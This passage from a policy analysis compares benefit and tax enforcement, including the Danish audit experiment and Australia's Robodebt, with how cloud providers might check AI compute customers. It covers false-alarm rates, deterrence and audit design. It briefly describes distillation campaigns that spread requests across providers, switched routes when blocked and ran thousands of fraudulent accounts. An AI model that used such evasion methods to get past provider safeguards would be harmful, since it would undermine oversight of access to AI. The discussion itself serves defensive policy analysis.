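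These rates come from audits of mid-2010s returns, adjusted statistically for income that auditors miss, so the 55 percent is partly modelled. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) projects the measured behaviour onto later years. According to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*, income with little or no outside reporting accounts for $179 billion, or 47 percent, of the tax individuals failed to report. The Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* reports that an update due in autumn 2025 was late.

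A Danish experiment gives better evidence about how people respond to checks. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, by Henrik Kleven and colleagues (2011), describes the experiment, which they ran with the Danish tax authority on a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited the 2006 returns of a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest.

Taxpayers had failed to declare about 0.3 percent of the income that employers, banks and others had already reported to the authority, and roughly 40 percent of the income that no one else had reported. Overall evasion was only about 2 percent because these third parties reported around 95 percent of all income.

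The following year, the authority sent letters to randomly chosen taxpayers, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50 percent chance of an audit. Both the letters and the earlier audits led people to declare more self-reported income. Neither had a detectable effect on how much they declared of the income that third parties reported, presumably because they were already declaring nearly all of it.

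Kleven and colleagues randomised the audits and the letters, but they couldn't randomise which income had an outside record. A builder who takes cash might be more willing to cheat than an office worker. However, how much self-reported income a person had explained evasion much better than characteristics such as age, sex and marital status. This fits the paper's explanation that most Danes with ordinary jobs have very little opportunity to cheat.

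The 0.3 percent is also a minimum. If an employer pays someone in cash and neither of them reports it, the employee's return will still match the payroll record. Third-party records work best when the third party has no reason to help the taxpayer lie. Employers often have a reason, since unreported pay can save them tax too, but in a large firm many people would have to keep the secret.

### Robodebt

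From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government compared the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income people had declared while receiving benefits. The tax records were accurate, but under the scheme, which became known as Robodebt, the government used them to demand money that many people didn't owe.

Australian benefits depended on income in each fortnight, while the tax record covered a whole year or a long period of employment. Where the figures seemed to conflict, the department wrote to ask the person for an explanation. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that might be several years old, the system spread the tax-office figure evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual earnings.

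Suppose Mia earns 1,200 Australian dollars a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job. She claims unemployment benefit for the second half and truthfully declares no earnings.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights | Whole year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What Mia earned each fortnight | $1,200 | $0 | $15,600 in total |
| What averaging assumed each fortnight | $600 | $600 | $15,600 in total |
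| Benefit claimed | No | Yes | |

The annual total is correct, but the system now records Mia as earning an undeclared $600 in every fortnight that she was on benefit. If, for simplicity, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, she appears to have been overpaid by $250 each time. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of $3,250, although she actually owes nothing.

Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Tom receives the benefit all year and earns $200 every second fortnight, which he conceals. Under the same rule, he is overpaid $50 in each of the 13 fortnights when he works, for a total of $650. Averaging turns his earnings into $100 every fortnight, which is within the allowance, so no debt is calculated.

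Officials had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, but staff usually investigated mismatches themselves and could ask employers for payslips. The automated scheme moved that work to the person accused. It also raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week, far more than staff could have examined properly. Michigan's fraud system had made a similar mistake with quarterly wages.

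#### The cost and the findings

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income wasn't enough to establish a debt against Deanna Amato, one of the people who had sued. It later agreed to repay the money it had collected this way.

When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class-action settlement in June 2021, he said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected around A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of those people may have been overpaid, but the averages couldn't show which ones or by how much. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs.

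A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging in this way didn't fit the law. The cabinet papers left out that advice when ministers approved the proposal in 2015. The commission also heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

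The government had expected the scheme to save billions, but according to the commission it cost about A$565 million more than it saved. Evidence from the inquiry led victims to reopen their case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay them another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

### When a true record gives the wrong answer

Britain avoided Robodebt's main error by collecting pay data as employers report it, but even monthly records can assign pay to the wrong month. Danielle Johnson, a school catering worker, was paid at the end of each month. When payday fell on a weekend, her employer paid her early, and Universal Credit counted two months' wages in one assessment period and none in the next. Claimants like her could earn a set amount in each period before their payment was reduced. She lost money, despite earning no more than usual, because she couldn't use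 that allowance in the period with no wages.

Johnson and three other women challenged this, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that DWP had acted irrationally by not dealing with the problem. The government then let DWP move one of the two wage payments into another month. People paid every four weeks still have 13 paydays a year but only 12 monthly benefit payments, so in one month each year they appear to have earned twice as much.

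Records can also be incomplete. Some parents and carers receive too little State Pension because officials never added their years of caring to their National Insurance records. An agency that trusted these records completely would underpay them for life and count the payments as accurate. Staff at the Department for Work and Pensions who review a sample of cases now contact pensioners as well as checking the department's files, so they can find errors that checking the files alone would not reveal.

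Payroll reports are better evidence than a claimant's own statement when they cover the same person, income and period as the benefit rule. If any of these differs, someone has to find out why before treating the mismatch as evidence of a false declaration. Mia's annual income was a good reason to ask her when she had worked, and her payslips or a call to her employer would have settled the matter.

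Britain's bank checks will raise the same difficulty. A balance of £18,000 may include compensation that doesn't count under the rules, or money that belongs to a relative. DWP has promised to look further before deciding, but a claimant may not answer its questions. In its sample reviews, DWP suspends and then ends the claims of people who don't engage. If it does the same after a report from a bank, some people could lose their benefit because of money that should not have been counted.

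## What the benefit evidence implies for checking cloud customers

Benefit agencies know much more about their own mistakes than cloud companies know about theirs, but benefit claimants differ from cloud customers. Claimants are numerous and often poor, and the law entitles them to the money if they meet the conditions. The largest cloud customers are mostly companies with compliance staff. A provider that has rented 10,000 chips to a customer can call about a missing form and get an answer. It can also generally turn a customer away for reasons a benefit office could not use.

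SNAP's error rate is calculated from dollar totals, which works because ten overpayments of $100 cost about as much as one of $1,000. Missed violations in AI can't be totaled this way, because ninety-nine might do no harm while the hundredth helps someone build a weapon. A provider could therefore reasonably accept more false alarms than a school-meals office should.

Some violators are also much better organised than a claimant who hides a second job. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese AI companies of systematically copying American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies spread their requests over many providers and resellers, and switched automatically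 to another route when one was blocked. The nearest equivalent in benefit fraud is the thieves who claimed pandemic unemployment money in strangers' names.

The comparison fits the millions of individuals and small firms that use hosted models better than it fits large customers. Tarn Imaging, the fictional X-ray start-up, has no compliance department and could easily miss an email.

Nobody seems to have compared AI reporting duties with benefits, though some writers have compared them with tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that tax authorities already hold records on many AI companies and can check new filings against them. It adds that small firms would cope better with a familiar tax process than with a new kind of regulation, for which they might have to hire consultants.

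Banking is a closer model for declarations of intended use. Under the international standards described in *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), banks must understand the purpose of a customer relationship as well as the customer's identity. But banks see their customers' payments, which reveal much more about purpose than a cloud customer's chip-hours do.

### The error rates that exist

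No cloud company appears to have published an error rate for its customer checks. The closest figure is Anthropic's count of accounts banned for violations of any kind. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans.

Anthropic therefore reversed about 10.6 percent of the bans that people appealed. In the second half of 2024 it reversed 4.2 percent (1,500 of 36,000 appeals), according to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). The increase could mean that Anthropic now bans more people wrongly, or that it reads appeals more carefully.

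Neither percentage is an error rate for all bans, because there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans in 2026. If Anthropic had been wrong about the other accounts equally often, it would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million. The real number is probably far lower, since someone who creates fraudulent accounts in bulk has little reason to appeal each one, but the published counts aren't enough to confirm this.

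Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) worked with the US government to test five commercial document-and-selfie checks on 3,991 people, who used their own phones (*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*). The products wrongly rejected 10.5, 14.3, 14.6, 15.8 and 53.1 percent of them. One product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than its average.

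These rates are much higher than most of those NIST found for face-matching software alone, because a person can also fail if a photograph is blurred or the software can't read a document. The participants didn't learn whether they had passed, so they couldn't try again as a real customer often can. On the other hand, Fatima and colleagues left out people who gave up partway, some of them for technical reasons. The researchers kept the products anonymous and measured only wrongful rejections, so a strict product might have been better at stopping impostors.

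Sanctions-list screening has better figures on both false alarms and missed violators. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) compared fixed rules with freely available language models on Turkish variants of names. One rule passed 24.4 innocent customers per 1,000 to a second stage of review and missed 1.8 percent of the listed people who had set off an alert. The best model passed on 0.6 innocent customers per 1,000 and missed 1.5 percent. A stricter rule about dates missed 49.1 percent without reducing the second-stage work. So a better check can cut false alarms without letting more violators through, at least when the violators are on a list, which a newly formed front company won't be.

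### A provider with 100,000 customers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A provider has 100,000 customers, of whom 50 are violators. Its check catches 90 percent of the violators and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. It finds 45 violators, misses 5 and flags 1,999 legitimate customers, so only about one flagged customer in 45 is a violator.

Now suppose the provider checks only its 1,000 largest users, who include 40 of the violators. It catches 36 of them and wrongly flags about 19 legitimate companies, so almost two thirds of the flagged customers are violators. It misses the other 4 and the 10 violators among its smaller customers.

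The provider then adds a yearly form that every customer must return to keep access. If 5 percent of legitimate customers fail to return it, about 5,000 lose access. The form might not catch any violators, because a front company would make sure to return it on time.

| Policy | Violators caught | Violators missed | Legitimate customers flagged or cut off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check everyone | 45 | 5 | 1,999 |
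| Check the 1,000 largest | 36 | 14 | About 19 |
| Check the 1,000 largest and require a yearly form from everyone | 36 | 14 | About 5,000 |

Checking everyone catches nine more violators than checking the largest users, but it also produces 1,980 more false flags, or 220 for each extra violator. If each flag leads to a ten-minute phone call, that is about 37 hours of calls per extra violator, which seems well worth it if it prevents a serious attack. Checking everyone is much harder to justify if flagged customers lose access for a month. The case for it therefore depends as much on what the provider does to flagged customers as on how accurately it flags them.

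The assumed 2 percent is also too low for some checks. If the provider required a selfie from everyone, the best product that Fatima and colleagues tested would reject about 10,500 legitimate customers on the first attempt.

### When lying pays

Suppose a customer gains G by lying if nobody finds out. If someone does, with probability p, the customer loses the gain and pays a penalty F. On average, lying pays when

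(1 − p)G > pF

The penalty therefore has to exceed (1 − p)/p times the gain, where p is the share of lies detected. If the provider or the government detects half of all lies, a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough. If they detect only 5 percent, it must exceed 19 times the gain.

American export fines are far below that for a large transaction. The maximum administrative fine is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to BIS's *Penalties*. If the gain equals the transaction's value, a fine of twice that value deters a liar only when the chance of detection is above one in three. At a 5 percent chance of detection, the fixed amount deters only violations worth less than about $19,700. Tarn's month on 1,000 chips would cost more than that even at three cents per chip-hour. China's export fines are five to ten times the illegal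 turnover, and the largest would deter at a detection rate of about 9 percent.

David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, told Congress in February 2026 that the fines were "not enough to punish and deter bad actors", according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* (2026). Two weeks earlier, BIS had announced a $252 million fine against the equipment maker Applied Materials, the largest the law allowed. For an established company, though, F also includes a possible export ban from BIS and up to 20 years in prison for a criminal conviction.

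Nobody knows p for export violations, because there is no count of the violations that BIS didn't find. BIS completed 1,840 checks on exported goods and their users in fiscal 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in July that investigators had more leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. More investigators would therefore probably raise p without any new reporting duty.

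An audit rate can be a poor guide to p, the chance that a lie is caught, when someone else holds a record. The US tax agency audited 0.5 percent of individual returns in 2016, half the rate of 2010, according to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022). If audits were the only way to expose a lie, the penalty would have to exceed 199 times the gain to deter lying. But Americans declare nearly all their wages, because their employers also report them to the agency.

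#### Do people respond to the odds?

Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2019), in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, tested the formula with Uruguay's tax authority, which wrote to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. Some letters contained only general information, while others added the chance of an audit and the size of the penalty. Firms that received the extra information paid about 6.3 percent more tax. The figures came from small random samples of similar firms, so one firm might read that its chance of an audit was 8 percent and another that it was 15 percent, but firms responded about equally whatever figures they received.

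A separate group of firms learned that they had either a 25 or a 50 percent chance of an audit, and again the higher number had little extra effect. In a later survey, firms that had received the audit statistics thought an audit was less likely than other firms did. Bergolo and colleagues conclude that the letters worked by frightening firms, as a scarecrow frightens birds.

In the Danish tax experiment, by contrast, Kleven and colleagues found that the letter had a larger effect when it gave a higher chance of an audit. The higher chance was 100%, which may be hard to ignore. The countries and taxpayers also differed.

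A small AI company might well react like the Uruguayan firms, in which case a credible warning would improve its declarations even if the provider audited few customers. A large company with lawyers is more likely to work out its chances of being audited.

#### Customers beyond the law's reach

If a company in Shenzhen rents chips through a front in another country, an American court can do very little to the company. The front may lose an account and a deposit. The penalty F is then close to zero, and lying is worthwhile at any detection rate below 100 percent, so raising the maximum legal penalty doesn't help.

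Catching individual accounts also helps less when a violator has many. If a check had individually caught 90 percent of the roughly 24,000 fraudulent Claude accounts in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), about 2,400 would still have been running. The provider would do better to link the accounts and close them together, which raises the chance of stopping the whole campaign, or to limit what any new account can do until it passes stronger checks, which reduces what a violator gains from each false declaration.

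The November 2026 US rule penalizes chip sellers for supplying the wrong customers. American courts can usually reach these sellers, which gives them good reason to investigate their customers. But BIS doesn't punish a seller for refusing a legitimate customer, so a seller with any doubt about Tarn has good reason to drop it.

### Whom to check

The hypothetical provider avoided nearly all its false alarms by checking only large users. Heim and colleagues argue for the same approach in frontier AI, where thorough checks on a few big companies can replace light checks on everyone. Britain's benefit department gets a good return from concentrating on the claims most likely to be wrong.

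A size threshold works only if the dangerous customers are large and can't make themselves look small. In the invented example, if half of the 40 large violators split their work among small accounts, the provider catches 18 and misses 32. A customer can evade the US threshold of 12 million TPP in the same way, by renting from several unrelated companies. A threshold is also the wrong tool for catching someone who wants help with a pathogen, because a few hundred questions to a hosted model use hardly any computing power.

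Random audits let SNAP and Britain's benefit department estimate errors that nobody had reported. These audits work because errors in those programmes are common. If 50 of a provider's 100,000 customers were violators, a random audit of 1,000 customers would find an average of 0.5 violators and would have about a 60 percent chance of finding none. A provider should therefore use random audits to measure more common problems, such as out-of-date ownership details, and look for rare violators by selecting customers who seem suspicious. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) addresses a similar conflict in US tax audits, where an agency wants both to recover money and to learn how much evasion there is.

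*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) works out mathematically how often to audit each type of declaration. One of its examples is a US benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. In its model, the auditor announces the audit rates, and applicants then respond in whatever way is worst for the auditor.

Broadly, providers should audit a declaration more often when a liar would gain more from it. Suppose falsely claiming to be a university lab is worth $100,000, falsely claiming the US exception for recommender systems is worth $1 million, and getting caught in either lie costs $2 million in total. Auditing 5 percent of the labs and 50 percent of the recommenders then removes the expected profit from both lies. Under the model's assumptions, an auditor gains nothing by changing these rates after seeing the declarations, so a provider could use a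 simple scheme with fixed rates.

Das and colleagues assume that an audit always exposes a lie and that the liar is then penalized. An audit of a company's registration might expose nearly every lie, but an audit of intended use without access to the code wouldn't. A front company might also never be penalized.

### Which evidence to use

The tax and benefit evidence strongly supports using metering data, because people rarely hide what someone else has already reported. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes that compute providers count the tokens, or pieces of text, that AI companies process. Tax authorities could then compare these counts with what the companies declare. According to the paper, however, counting tokens reliably from outside a company's system is still an unsolved problem.

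Chip-hours are much easier to count, and a provider could use them immediately to check how much computing a customer declared. But a provider that treated an unexpectedly busy month as proof of a false declaration of purpose would repeat the mistake of Australia's Robodebt scheme, which treated a mismatch between averaged and reported income as proof of a debt.

The comparison with employers' wage reports also depends on who keeps the record. A cloud company earns more when a customer uses more, so it has a reason not to check its customers carefully. Its bills are still fairly good evidence, because it would have to falsify its own accounts to hide a large customer from the government.

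With a reusable credential, a customer could pass one thorough check and show the result to every provider. American schools similarly accept another programme's finding that a family is poor enough for free meals. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes credentials for AI agents that carry out transactions. A registered company would be responsible for each agent, and a business dealing with the agent could verify its credential without learning who owned it. Investigators could identify the owner later if they needed to.

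The same idea could solve Tarn's problem with its venture fund. The fund would show its investors' names to a trusted checker, which would certify to the provider that none came from a restricted country, without revealing the names. But this works only while the ownership stays the same and the customer keeps control of the credential, which it could lend to someone else. A mistake by the checker would affect Tarn at every provider at once, and no credential can certify what a customer will do in the future.

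### Before a customer loses access

The Medicaid and school-meal evidence shows that people who don't answer letters are often eligible. It doesn't prove that reminders would fix the problem, though the San Francisco study of food benefits suggests that more time helps. A cloud company can remind customers cheaply by putting a notice on the page where they manage their chips. If reminders brought in four fifths of the invented provider's missing forms, about 1,000 legitimate customers would lose access instead of 5,000.

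Reminders are appropriate for missing paperwork but not for a suspected violation, because a company could finish a 30-day training run during a 30-day warning. The provider could instead pause the customer's largest jobs while it investigates and leave ordinary services running, which would limit the harm if the suspicion were wrong.

Evidence from benefits programs also gives some support to human review. When Michigan re-examined its fraud findings, it reversed a smaller share of those an investigator had seen than of those the computer had made alone. The US tax agency says an examiner reviews every case its AI selects, but *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* (2025) reports that experts warn examiners may be reluctant to overrule the software.

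Rare violations make a reviewer's job even harder. In the example where the provider checks everyone, a reviewer who clears every flagged customer without reading anything is right 98 percent of the time and misses every violator. The provider could test for this by adding some known violations to the queue. Human review won't help much if the reviewer has only the information the software had, which may happen when a customer uses confidential computing or has a zero-retention contract.

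Appeals correct some of the remaining mistakes, as Anthropic's 42,000 reversals show. But most people accused of fraud in Michigan never appealed, even though most of the findings against them were wrong. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, users must log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form, which could be difficult for someone whose account was stolen. Appeals are also less useful when the provider can't reveal its evidence, for example because it came from an intelligence agency. An organised violator with thousands of accounts could also flood the system with appeals.

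A provider could estimate what share of its unappealed bans were wrong by re-examining a random sample of them. If 5 percent were wrong, a sample of 1,000 would usually give an estimate within about 1.4 percentage points of that figure. Reviewing 1,000 bans would be a small job for a company that handled 398,000 appeals in six months.

### Publishing the errors

SNAP's published error rates show outsiders which states make the most mistakes, and publishing them has changed how states behave. Cloud companies could start by publishing the numbers they already have. Egan and Heim would require providers to record every acceptance and refusal of a customer above the computing threshold. A useful report would separate refusals for identity failures, ownership problems and suspected misuse, and give the number later reversed in each group.

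The US tax agency has resisted disclosing how its software chooses audits, because taxpayers could learn to avoid selection. That is a reasonable objection to publishing the warning signs used to check cloud customers. It is a weak objection to publishing an overall error rate, because a violator would learn almost nothing from knowing that, for example, 4 percent of refusals were wrong.

Missed violations are harder to report accurately, because a provider can't count the ones it never found. It could hire testers to apply with false documents or invented owners, as researchers did with company-formation agents, and report how many were approved. This would help measure how well the provider's checks catch ordinary fraud, but it would be much less useful for judging whether they catch a state-backed company that can set up a real business with real staff.

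Publishing only one of the two rates would also be risky. SNAP's experience suggests that if governments judge providers only on missed violations, providers will find it easiest to refuse anyone whose circumstances are complicated.
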